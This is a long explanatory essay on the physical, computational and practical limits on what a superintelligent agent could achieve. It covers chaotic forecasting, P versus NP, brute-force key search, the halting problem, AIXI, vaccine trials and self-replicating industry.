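Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurements extends the forecast by log₂ 1,000, or about ten, days. Extending a forecast from 10 days to 100 would take measurements about 10^27 times as precise. More computing power doesn't change this, because the formula already assumes that the forecaster calculates perfectly.

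Even this may be too optimistic for the atmosphere, because errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Suppose an error takes a day to spread from the second-largest scale to the largest, half a day to spread from the third-largest to the second-largest, a quarter of a day for the step before that, and so on. The error then reaches the largest scale within 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 days, however small it was at the start. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested that the real atmosphere might behave this way, so that no improvement in measurement could extend forecasts past a fixed limit.

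Heninger and Johnson put the practical horizon for weather forecasts at about ten days. Beyond that, they report, a simulation is less accurate than the usual weather for the date. They note that forecasts have improved at a roughly steady pace, and they guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge this horizon in *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days and remained skilful for more than 30 days. No forecaster could have made those adjustments in advance, because they depended on knowing the later weather. The same starting conditions reduced a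 different model's errors by at most 21%, so much of the gain probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own faults.

The result is still evidence that better observations could extend forecasts past two weeks. It is weaker evidence about the ultimate limit, because machine-learning models tend to blur the smallest motions of the air, where errors grow fastest, and this could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

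### Predicting averages instead

A forecaster who can't predict what will happen on a particular day may still be able to predict the odds. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July, but past records give a good estimate of the chance. An insurer or a builder often needs only that estimate. Casinos likewise make money from roulette by knowing the odds, without predicting individual spins.

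Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such patterns, but they describe two cases in which the approach fails. In some chaotic systems, the odds change unpredictably over time, as they would for a roulette wheel that kept warping. Other systems can settle into several different kinds of behaviour, and tiny differences at the start may decide which. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind is coming can't rely on the averages of any one of them. Some patterns may survive even then, such as the way a turbulent fluid divides its energy between large and small swirls, but knowing them recovers very little of the detail that chaos has destroyed.

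Averages also don't help when one particular event matters. A general planning to cross the sea on a certain night needs to know the weather that night. He may still be able to wait until the last day and use a short-range forecast, or choose a plan that depends less on the weather. People handle much of the weather's unpredictability this second way, with roofs, reservoirs and crop insurance.

### Steering without long-range prediction

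An agent that can keep acting has an easier task than one that has to predict everything at the start. Touchette and Lloyd tested their theorem on a standard example of chaos, in which a number x between 0 and 1 changes at each step by the rule

x_next = r x(1 − x).

When r is 3.7825, x jumps about without ever settling into a pattern. It would stay constant at one value, about 0.7355, but the slightest error drives it away. The controller waits until x comes close to this value, measures x, and makes a small change to r that pushes x back. In one simulation, the controller held x there from step 50 to step 150. When the controller switched off, x became chaotic again almost at once.

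The theorem gives the minimum amount of observation this takes. Suppose every available action lets the uncertainty grow by at least λ bits per step. The best a blind controller can do is then ΔH_open = −λ, so a controller that observes I bits per step achieves

ΔH_closed ≤ I − λ.

To hold the system steady, the controller needs ΔH_closed ≥ 0. This requires I ≥ λ, meaning the controller must observe at least as many bits as the system loses.

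With r at 3.7825, the loss is 0.59 bits per step, so the range of uncertainty grows by a factor of about 1.5 each step. To keep x within a 3-millimetre interval, the controller would have to measure it to within 2 millimetres. Touchette and Lloyd simulated around 10,000 paths at each of four settings, with losses from 0.25 to 0.79 bits per step. A controller that measured x on an evenly divided scale came close to the theoretical limit. A controller with random noise in its readings did clearly worse, because it often made the same correction for quite different values of x.

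If errors double every day and only one quantity is uncertain, an agent needs at least 100 bits in total to either predict or control a system for 100 days, which is a small amount of information. A controller can gather the bits at one a day with a crude instrument, but a forecaster needs all 100 in the first measurement, which would have to be accurate to 30 decimal places. The best atomic clocks, among the most precise instruments ever built, manage about 18.

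Control becomes much harder when a system can deviate from its target in many ways at once. The atmosphere can do so in a vast number of independent ways, and an agent trying to control them all would need sensors and machinery almost everywhere. Corrections also have to arrive in time. If errors double every day and the agent can act only once a week, each error grows 128-fold between corrections and may be too large for the agent to reverse.

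### When a small push is enough

The sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to predict can also help an agent steer them. One commenter on the essay suggests calling such systems "steerable", because a tiny push today can produce a large change later. If differences double every day, the effect of a push grows about a thousandfold in ten days.

But the agent's uncertainty grows as fast as the effect of its push. Suppose it pushes an object by a millimetre while knowing the object's position only to within a metre. After ten days the push has moved the object by a metre, but the uncertainty has grown to a kilometre, so the agent can't tell whether the push helped. To steer with a small push, an agent has to know the system's state more precisely than the size of the push, and know how the system will respond.

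Spaceflight often meets these conditions, because spacecraft move through nearly empty space under forces that engineers can calculate. In the 1980s NASA redirected ISEE-3, a spacecraft launched to study the solar wind, to fly past a comet. The craft had little fuel left for such a journey, so controllers used small, well-timed burns and several passes of the Moon to make large changes to its path. They also kept tracking it and correcting its course.

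Pushing a system once and then ignoring it is much less reliable. As another commenter notes, a chaotic system soon stops doing what the agent wanted if the agent loses contact with it. An agent that has to leave can sometimes prevent this by setting up something that keeps observing and correcting the system, as a homeowner does by setting a thermostat before going on holiday.

### Are people chaotic?

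Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in the sense organs of living animals can all behave chaotically under some conditions and regularly under others. Nobody knows which better describes a whole brain. Uncertainty at the scale of atoms might grow until it affects what a person does, or some non-chaotic process in between might stop it. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in principle. The evidence from neurons shows that this is possible, but not how much of human behaviour chaos affects.

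Anyone simulating a brain has to simplify, for instance by describing each neuron with a few numbers. If neurons amplify tiny disturbances in their proteins, that description may not be detailed enough, and the simulation might have to follow individual proteins or even atoms. Copying a particular brain would then be harder, and Heninger and Johnson suggest that reaching general AI by simulating a brain could be far more difficult too.

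A commenter replies that such detail matters only for predicting exactly what a given person will think hours or days later. An AI could think as well as that person without having the same thoughts. If the brain benefits from unpredictability, a random number generator could supply it. This reply is persuasive because two perfect copies of a chaotic brain would soon begin to think different thoughts, and neither would become less intelligent.

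Heninger and Johnson also argue that unpredictable people would be harder to manipulate, at least if the aim is precise control over a long period. But much manipulation doesn't require precision. An advertiser needs enough customers to respond, but doesn't need to know which ones will. Someone who talks to a victim every day can watch each reaction and adjust, just as repeated corrections can steer a chaotic system. Unpredictability is a better defence against a plan that has to work on a particular person at a particular moment, with no second attempt.

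### When the other side reacts

Other agents can undo an intervention, even if they aren't intelligent. Someone who tries to cool a room by opening a window slightly will fail if a thermostat turns up the heating. The thermostat needs no information about the window or the person's aim, as long as it can measure the temperature and respond quickly. The person can still cool the room by opening the window so wide that the heater can't keep up, or by switching the thermostat off.

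An agent can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses by rolling a fair die will lose one game in three on average, whether the opponent is a child or a superintelligence. The opponent could do better only by seeing the die, influencing it, or choosing after seeing the player's move.

A player who uses this defence, choosing moves by rolling a die, can't take advantage of a weak opponent either. The defence also works only when the options are about equally good. In chess, most legal moves are bad, so a player who moved at random would lose to almost anyone. A player can choose randomly among several good moves to hide which one is coming, but has to find those moves first.

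Reactions can also make the future easier to predict. A train's position is much easier to forecast than that of a leaf in the wind, because the driver and signallers keep correcting the train's speed to match the timetable. A passenger can therefore predict roughly where the train will be at nine o'clock without knowing about the wind, the hills or the weight of the other passengers.

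## Problems that stay hard on any computer

An agent that has observed everything it needs still has to work out what to do. For some problems, the work grows so quickly with size that no computer could finish it. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through a set of addresses. With 10 addresses there are 181,440 possible trips, and a laptop can measure them all in under a second. With 30 addresses there are 4.4 × 10^30. Even if measuring a trip took only one operation, all the world's computers, at roughly 10^21 operations a second, would need about 140 years.

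### How work grows with size

Computer scientists describe a method by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Finding the largest number in a list of n numbers takes about n steps, since a program has to look at each number once. Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers) by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications, so doubling n makes the job eight times as long. Trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2^n steps, so each extra choice doubles the work.

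How much an agent gains from a faster computer depends on the kind of problem it faces. The table shows what an agent would gain from 10^32 times as much computation.

| Steps needed | Example | Largest problem the agent can now solve |
|---|---|---|
| n | Finding the largest number in a list | 10^32 times larger |
| n² | Comparing every item with every other | 10^16 times larger |
| n³ | Multiplying matrices by the textbook method | 46 billion times larger |
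| 2^n | Trying every combination of yes-or-no choices | 106 more choices |

The third figure is the cube root of 10^32, and the last is the base-2 logarithm of 10^32. An agent that could previously search every combination of 100 binary choices could now search every combination of 206.

Better methods also help. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs only about n^2.25 steps and that no method can improve on that exponent. If the proof is right, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by 4.8 instead of 8. The gain may not appear at the sizes people use in practice.

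### What P and NP mean

A yes-or-no problem is in P if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check within a limit of that kind. "Is there a round trip through these towns shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the distances in a proposed trip. If the answer is no, there may be no short proof.

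Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a trip with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so his was within a hundredth of one percent of the best. They proved in May 2004 that his trip was the shortest, so the extra year of work would not have given a driver a better route. The whole computation used the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer.

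Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has published an accepted proof. The question about round trips is NP-complete, so a fast method for all its cases would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

### How firm these limits are

Landauer's limit follows from well-tested physics, but people believe NP-complete problems are hard mainly because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed. AI systems now appear to have refuted one popular version of that belief.

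That version concerned 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. The task is to set each of n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that even the best method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered algorithm that needs fewer. The exponent still grows almost in proportion to n, but it includes a factor that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

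Impagliazzo and Paturi were soon helping to organise an independent review, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) already treat the hypothesis as false in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. They propose returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, that the exponent can't fall to the input's length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. Many results that relied on the newer hypothesis still hold under the older one, with only slightly smaller exponents.

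The new algorithms have no practical use, because the helpful factor shrinks so slowly. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that Anthropic's version beats the best older methods on general 3-SAT only above about 2^(2.2 trillion) variables. His improvements lower this to about 2^(8.6 billion), which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

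A month later the same two companies published proofs that another problem is hard. They claim that no arithmetic circuit of reasonable size can calculate the permanent, a sum that differs from the determinant of a matrix only in its plus and minus signs. This is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP but doesn't settle P ≠ NP itself. Software has checked Anthropic's proof, but the company said no human mathematician had, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has long written about P and NP, responded that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, Root.cz reports.

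### Trying every key

Encryption uses deliberately hard problems. A 256-bit key is a string of 256 zeros and ones. If an attacker can find the right key only by testing all the possible ones, they would have to test 2^256, or about 1.2 × 10^77, keys.

At Bremermann's limit, a kilogram of matter processes 1.36 × 10^50 bits a second, so a computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10^24 kilograms, could process 8 × 10^74 bits a second. If testing each key took only one bit of processing, the computer would get through the whole list of keys in about 140 seconds. The speed limit alone would therefore not prevent a computer of that mass from breaking the code.

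The energy limit gives a completely different answer. If the machine erases just one bit for each key it counts through, at room temperature, Landauer's limit requires

1.2 × 10^77 × 2.9 × 10^-21 = 3.3 × 10^56 joules.

The Sun gives off 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would take its entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years, roughly two trillion times the age of the universe. Converting the whole Earth to energy would supply less than a hundred-trillionth of the energy needed. Energy is therefore the binding limit on this machine, so its enormous speed does not help.

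Shorter keys are far less secure. Counting through every 128-bit key at Landauer's limit would take about 10^18 joules, which the world's power stations generate in three or four days. Present computers would use millions of times more energy, but no law of physics rules out the search.

A reversible computer could test each key without erasing anything, so Landauer's limit would apply only to errors and the final answer. If it erased one bit for every million keys, perhaps to correct a mistake, it would still need the Sun's output for about 3 × 10^16 years. With no errors, speed would be the limit. Lloyd roughly estimated that ordinary matter could perform 10^40 operations a second per kilogram. At that rate, an Earth-mass computer would take about 60,000 years to test every key using one operation each, and testing a real key takes many operations.

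**Quantum search.** A quantum computer can run Grover's algorithm, which finds one item among N in about √N steps. For a 256-bit key that means roughly 2.7 × 10^38 steps, about as many as an ordinary computer would need for a 128-bit key. The quantum computer doesn't test every key at once and read off the right one, a misunderstanding Aaronson warns against at the top of his blog (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

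Those steps must run one after another. At a billion a second, they would take about 8 × 10^21 years. A million quantum computers sharing the work would finish only a thousand times sooner, because each would search a millionth of the keys and the square root of a million is a thousand. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum method does fundamentally better if it can learn about the key only by testing guesses.

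Some problems have structure that a quantum computer can exploit. Shor's algorithm factors large numbers quickly, which would break much of the encryption that protects internet traffic. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2008 that exponential quantum speed-ups always need such structure, at least when speed is measured by how often the computer consults its input. The company Physical Superintelligence announced an AI-generated proof in November 2026, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI*, but the proof has not been peer reviewed.

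All these figures assume that the attacker has no shortcut, but nobody has proved that any cipher in common use is free of them. In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, listed a report that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, the methods meant to resist quantum computers. The energy calculation also rules out only trying every key. An attacker may still read the message by stealing the key, bribing someone who has it or tampering with the computer that uses it.

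### The argument from complexity

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, used computational complexity to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly redesign itself into something godlike. His main example was computational chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the field began in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the number of steps rises steeply with their size. Naam pointed out that even the fastest methods, which are also the least accurate, take about N² steps for a molecule of size N.

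A trillionfold gain in computing power allows those fast methods to handle molecules a million times larger. But a standard high-accuracy method takes about N^7 steps for a molecule of size N, so the same gain allows molecules only some 50 times larger. If every added particle doubled the work, the gain would allow only about 40 more particles.

Naam then applied this to intelligence. Suppose designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort, and an AI is twice as intelligent as the team that built it. With twice the effort, it could design a mind only √2 (about 1.4) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. In a later post he presented a reader's spreadsheet in which self-improvement levelled off under almost every assumption except that difficulty rises in direct proportion to intelligence.

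Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, restates the general argument as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard classes, such as NP-complete problems.
2. Nobody can solve such tasks except at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
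5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all this is true, even a great many superhuman AIs would change little.

### Why hard problems are often manageable

The first premise is flawed because NP-completeness concerns a problem's worst cases, and the cases people meet in practice are often much easier. Gwern cites an exact solution for the shortest round trip through 85,900 cities, and a planning problem with 20 million true-or-false variables that a program solved in under 15 seconds, not counting setup time.

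Approximate answers to hard problems are often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An airline that could plan its routes that well would have little reason to look for the shortest ones.

An agent can also change the problem into an easier one. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Naam had mentioned protein folding as a field with exponentially hard cases, and AlphaFold later predicted the shapes of many proteins without simulating how they fold. It could do so partly because evolution kept sequences that fold reliably, so biologists rarely need to solve the hardest cases.

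Complexity classes also ignore constant factors. If two agents both need 2^n steps to solve a problem with n binary choices, one that takes each step a million times faster can handle about 20 more choices in the same time. Gwern quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as much as computers. Machines would then only need better rules of thumb than ours to outdo people.

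Finally, a small edge can decide a contest. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated about 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, had peaked at about 2,882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game against him. Ignoring draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, a trader's advantage from a 1% higher annual return compounds over time.

### Where each side is right

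Naam is right that intelligence doesn't remove the exponential growth in the work that hard problems require. More computation helps an agent very little if it needs an exact answer to a typical case of a hard problem and has no shortcut. Breaking encryption meets all these conditions. Designers aim to make almost every key hard to find, and a key with 255 of its 256 bits correct won't decrypt the message.

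Gwern is right that few other tasks are like this, so we can learn little from complexity theory about how far machines can exceed people. Experience since Naam wrote supports this. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances have delivered most of the benefits people once expected from P = NP, while encryption has remained unbroken.

Some of the replies are weaker than they seem. Komodo's 476-point lead over Carlsen is a large difference in skill, so it doesn't show that a slight one would be decisive. A small edge also matters most where one side's gain is another's loss. If a drug designer finds a molecule 1% better than the last, it may capture the market, but it is still only 1% better as a drug.

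The dispute about self-improvement remains open. Gwern objects that an AI could always match itself by making a copy, and that Naam's conclusion that improvement levels off depends on a fixed supply of computation. An AI with steadily growing resources could keep improving even if each step took more work than the last. But Naam was mainly arguing against improvement "in the blink of an eye", and an AI that has to wait for new computers would improve more slowly than that. Neither writer measured how fast the difficulty of designing better minds rises, and N² was only an illustration.

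More computation also helps less if the agent uses it badly. Genewein and colleagues note that just giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess. Progress has come from better search methods, such as learning which moves are worth considering.

### Questions no program can always answer

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt or run forever. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program, H, could always determine this. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore runs forever if H outputs that it will halt, and halts if H outputs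 that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem about mathematics in 1931. In any consistent set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a machine can check, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved. Adding one of them as an axiom settles that statement, but the larger system has others that it can't settle.

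People can often tell whether a particular program will halt. Anyone can see that a program that prints "hello" once will halt. But nobody has a method that works reliably for all programs, and if somebody could write one down as instructions, a computer could follow it. For example, a short program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Knowing whether it halts would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or disprove since 1742.

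Genewein and colleagues note that it is widely held that a computer could simulate any physical process, but that Roger Penrose dissents, suggesting that consciousness may involve physics no computer can simulate. If the usual view is right, human mathematicians face the same limits as machines. People can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if they know that the axioms are consistent, and a machine given that fact could draw the same conclusion. Seeing that the statement is true therefore does not exempt people from Gödel's theorem, although it is sometimes said to.

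A real computer has finite memory, so in principle running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state would settle whether it ever halts. But a computer with only 300 bits of memory may pass through up to 2^300, or about 10^90, states first, so in practice the difficulty is again the amount of work. Engineers usually avoid that work by writing important programs in a form that makes their behaviour easy to prove.

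### The ideal learner that no computer can run

Marcus Hutter combined ideal prediction with ideal planning in a mathematical agent named AIXI. It starts without knowing what world it is in, and it treats every world that a computer program could simulate as a possibility. At each step it does the following:

1. It gives each possible world a starting weight of about 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A world whose program is 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.
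2. It updates the weights to fit everything it has observed so far.
3. It considers every possible plan, works out the reward each would bring in each world, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted average.

AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful later, and it stops once it knows enough. No agent gets a higher average reward across all computable worlds with these weights, though a specialised agent may do better in a particular world.

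The prediction part shows how efficiently a learner could use data. Suppose the agent has to predict a string of zeros and ones produced by a fixed rule, and always chooses the digit with more weight behind it. Each time it is wrong, it drops the worlds that gave the wrong digit, which held at least half of the remaining weight. After m mistakes, at most 2^-m of the weight is left. The true world keeps its starting weight of 2^-K, where K is the length of its program in bits, so m can never exceed K. If a 1,000-bit program can produce the string, the agent makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the string is.

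The amount of data also limits what a learner can identify. If 2^1,000 rules are equally likely and each digit can at best rule out half of them, even a perfect learner needs at least 1,000 digits to identify the right one.

It is hard to say how far people fall short of this ideal, because nobody can calculate K in general and people start with knowledge built up by evolution. Genewein and colleagues give a similar warning about language models. AIXI is a way of learning, so a fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data.

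No computer can run AIXI, because finding the weights requires solving the halting problem to know which programs eventually produce an output. A designer could avoid this by considering only programs up to a certain length and stopping each after a fixed time. But there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits (the length of 125 characters of text). Each extra bit doubles the number, so 10^32 times more computation would allow programs only 106 bits longer. The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with the number of steps. An agent with 10 possible actions at each step has 10^20 sequences to consider when it looks 20 steps ahead.

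Practical versions of AIXI therefore give up some generality. Researchers have built agents that consider a much narrower range of worlds. Genewein and colleagues say that training a large model to predict text is a limited approximation to AIXI's predictor, but they leave open how well today's systems approximate the planning part.

Another weakness of AIXI as a model of real agents is that it cannot treat itself as part of the world. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI. It therefore has no proper way to reason about changes to its own hardware, or about other agents like itself. In 2025 researchers proposed an extended theory to deal with both problems.

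## Why acting takes time, matter and energy

An agent with unlimited computing power would still have to carry out its plans. Experiments, construction and deliveries take time, and much of that time doesn't depend on how fast anyone thinks.

### Where the time goes in making a vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a useful example because its makers were in a hurry. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and US government researchers had settled on a design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine 340 days later, on 18 December.

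| Stage | Time taken | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the design | 2 days | Analysis of the genome |
| Making the first batch | 25 days | Chemical reactions, purifying, filling vials |
| Checking the batch and preparing the trial | 38 days | Safety tests, paperwork |
| Trials in people, up to the first main result | 8 months | Immune responses and infections |
| Final data and official review | 32 days | Safety follow-up, regulators |
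| The world's first billion doses, from all makers | About 4 more months | Factories, cold storage, people to give injections |

The design took only two days because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. A designer who thought infinitely fast would have saved only those two days. Most of the time went on trials, whose pace depended on people's bodies. Volunteers had two injections 28 days apart, and the main trial counted only infections that began at least 14 days after the second injection, so no volunteer could add to the result in under six weeks. The researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus. Twice as many volunteers would have roughly halved that wait, but would not have shortened the first six weeks.

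Better thinking can still shorten a trial by producing a better drug. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the drug's effect compared with the natural variation between patients, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting such a small benefit takes a large study. He thinks regulators could have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months, including six weeks for the two injections and the wait after them.

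Moderna and the US government also saved time by preparing for mass production before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Building a factory from scratch is slower. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The paper puts the fastest realistic time at six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Ford took eight to ten months just to convert an existing plant in Louisville to electric vehicles. Concrete has to harden, some specialised machines take over a year to arrive, and engineers have to install and test each production line. Good planning can overlap these jobs. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates in the article series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that robot crews working day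 and night could build a factory in three to six months.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force that is short of planes gains little from training more pilots. Amodei applies the idea to intelligence and lists five things that can limit what more of it achieves:

- **Slow processes.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments can't start until the last one has finished.
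- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only a little further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, trial rules and habits hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy.

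Physical law is permanent, but an intelligent agent can often get round the other limits if it has time. It might invent a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects those other limits to hold AI back a great deal at first and less later.

For biology, he guesses that millions of AI systems, each more able than a Nobel prizewinner, would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool, and for most of that time they weren't waiting for a slow experiment.

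Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average rate is at least as high in the first case. The length of the period matters because experiments take a minimum amount of time and some must follow others. Ten years leaves room for many rounds, each with thousands of experiments running in parallel, but one year leaves room for only a few. He presents all these figures as guesses.

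### Could a better reasoner skip the experiments?

Suppose a project needs n rounds of experiments, each with d months of thinking and w months of waiting. It takes

T = n(d + w).

A project with ten rounds, each requiring four months of thinking and two of waiting, takes five years. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take 20 months. If better reasoning also cut the rounds from ten to three, it would take six months. Amodei and his critics mainly disagree about how far the number of rounds can fall.

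In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, one commenter objects that he mostly imagines sped-up versions of the best humans, when AI could become radically smarter than any human. Yudkowsky had argued much more forcefully in 2008 that a smarter mind would need fewer observations. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The basic laws of physics are short, so an ideal reasoner could conceivably guess them from very little data.

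Biology is different because many of its facts are accidents of history. The laws of physics allow countless enzymes and don't determine which ones a human liver makes, so someone has to look. The limit on how fast an ideal learner can identify a rule also applies to experiments, so picking out the right one of 1,000 equally likely explanations takes about ten yes-or-no tests on average. But ten well-chosen tests can sometimes run at once, and one run of a gene sequencer returns billions of bits. Many human experiments settle very little, so the limit leaves a good reasoner plenty of room to improve on them.

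AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes, while a laboratory might take months or years to determine it, so many experiments are no longer needed. But AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades.

Automated laboratories have so far done more to speed up experiments than to replace them. In 2025 engineers at North Carolina State University described a system for making tiny light-emitting crystals that measured its reactions continuously, about every half second, instead of waiting for each one to finish. It collected at least ten times as much data as earlier systems of its kind. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 recipes for making a protein outside living cells and cut the cost by 40%.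 The work took six rounds of about 6,000 recipes each. Robots made each round far larger than a human team could manage, but the rounds still ran one after another. The companies didn't test how many recipes a human expert would have needed with the same robots, so we don't know how many experiments the model's reasoning saved.

AI can also save time by choosing experiments for which some of the work has already been done. Genewein and colleagues mention systems in which AI agents pit hypotheses against each other to find new uses for existing drugs. Doctors already know how safe these drugs are in people, so some early trials may be unnecessary, though researchers still have to test whether the drug works for the new disease.

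### Machines that build machines

The slowness of one factory limits an agent much less if the agent can build thousands of factories at once, and the quickest way to get thousands is for factories to build more factories. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call the resulting growth an industrial explosion, and in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) they divide it into three stages.

AI systems could raise physical output by taking over planning and management and giving human workers step-by-step instructions. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the productivity of individual workers and triple that of firms, while people leaving office jobs double the number of manual workers. These factors multiply to 12, which they round to a tenfold rise in physical output within a few years. They base the productivity estimates on how far the best manual workers and the best-run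 firms already outperform the average.

Once robots can do all the physical work, they can build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock of machines to double about once a year with present technology. In 2022 American manufacturers added about half as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth, so if they made only new equipment, they would take about two years to match the value of what they already had. Expert control of every machine might cut that time by a factor of two to four, though other costs would lengthen it.

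**Smaller machines.** Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. A machine shrunk to a tenth of its length has a thousandth of the mass but a hundredth of the surface area, so it can take in its own weight of material ten times as fast. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use these doubling times as a guide to how fast very advanced machines might double.

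They also expect growth to speed up, because manufacturers get better with practice. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take 3 + 1½ + ¾ + … = 6 years. That is impossible, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration within those six years.

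The fruit fly analogy is much weaker than the factory figures. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that living things show fast doubling is possible, but doubts that this tells us much about machines. A fruit fly only has to make another fruit fly, while a robot economy has to make bearings, lathes, chips and everything that goes into them.

### How fast could the whole supply chain double?

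Binder checked the yearly figure using US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The method comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Suppose an economy makes only machinery. If $100 of machinery makes $70 of new machinery a year, after paying for materials, and $10 wears out, the stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2 years. Binder did the equivalent calculation for all the industries together, requiring each one, such as steel, power or machine tools, to grow fast enough to supply the rest.

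*The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these results for plants that run around the clock except for normal maintenance stops. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, with all output reinvested | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers to replace workers | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy that cost more as easy supplies run out | 1.0 years |
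| Delays in building and delivery | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to people instead of new factories | 2.2 years |

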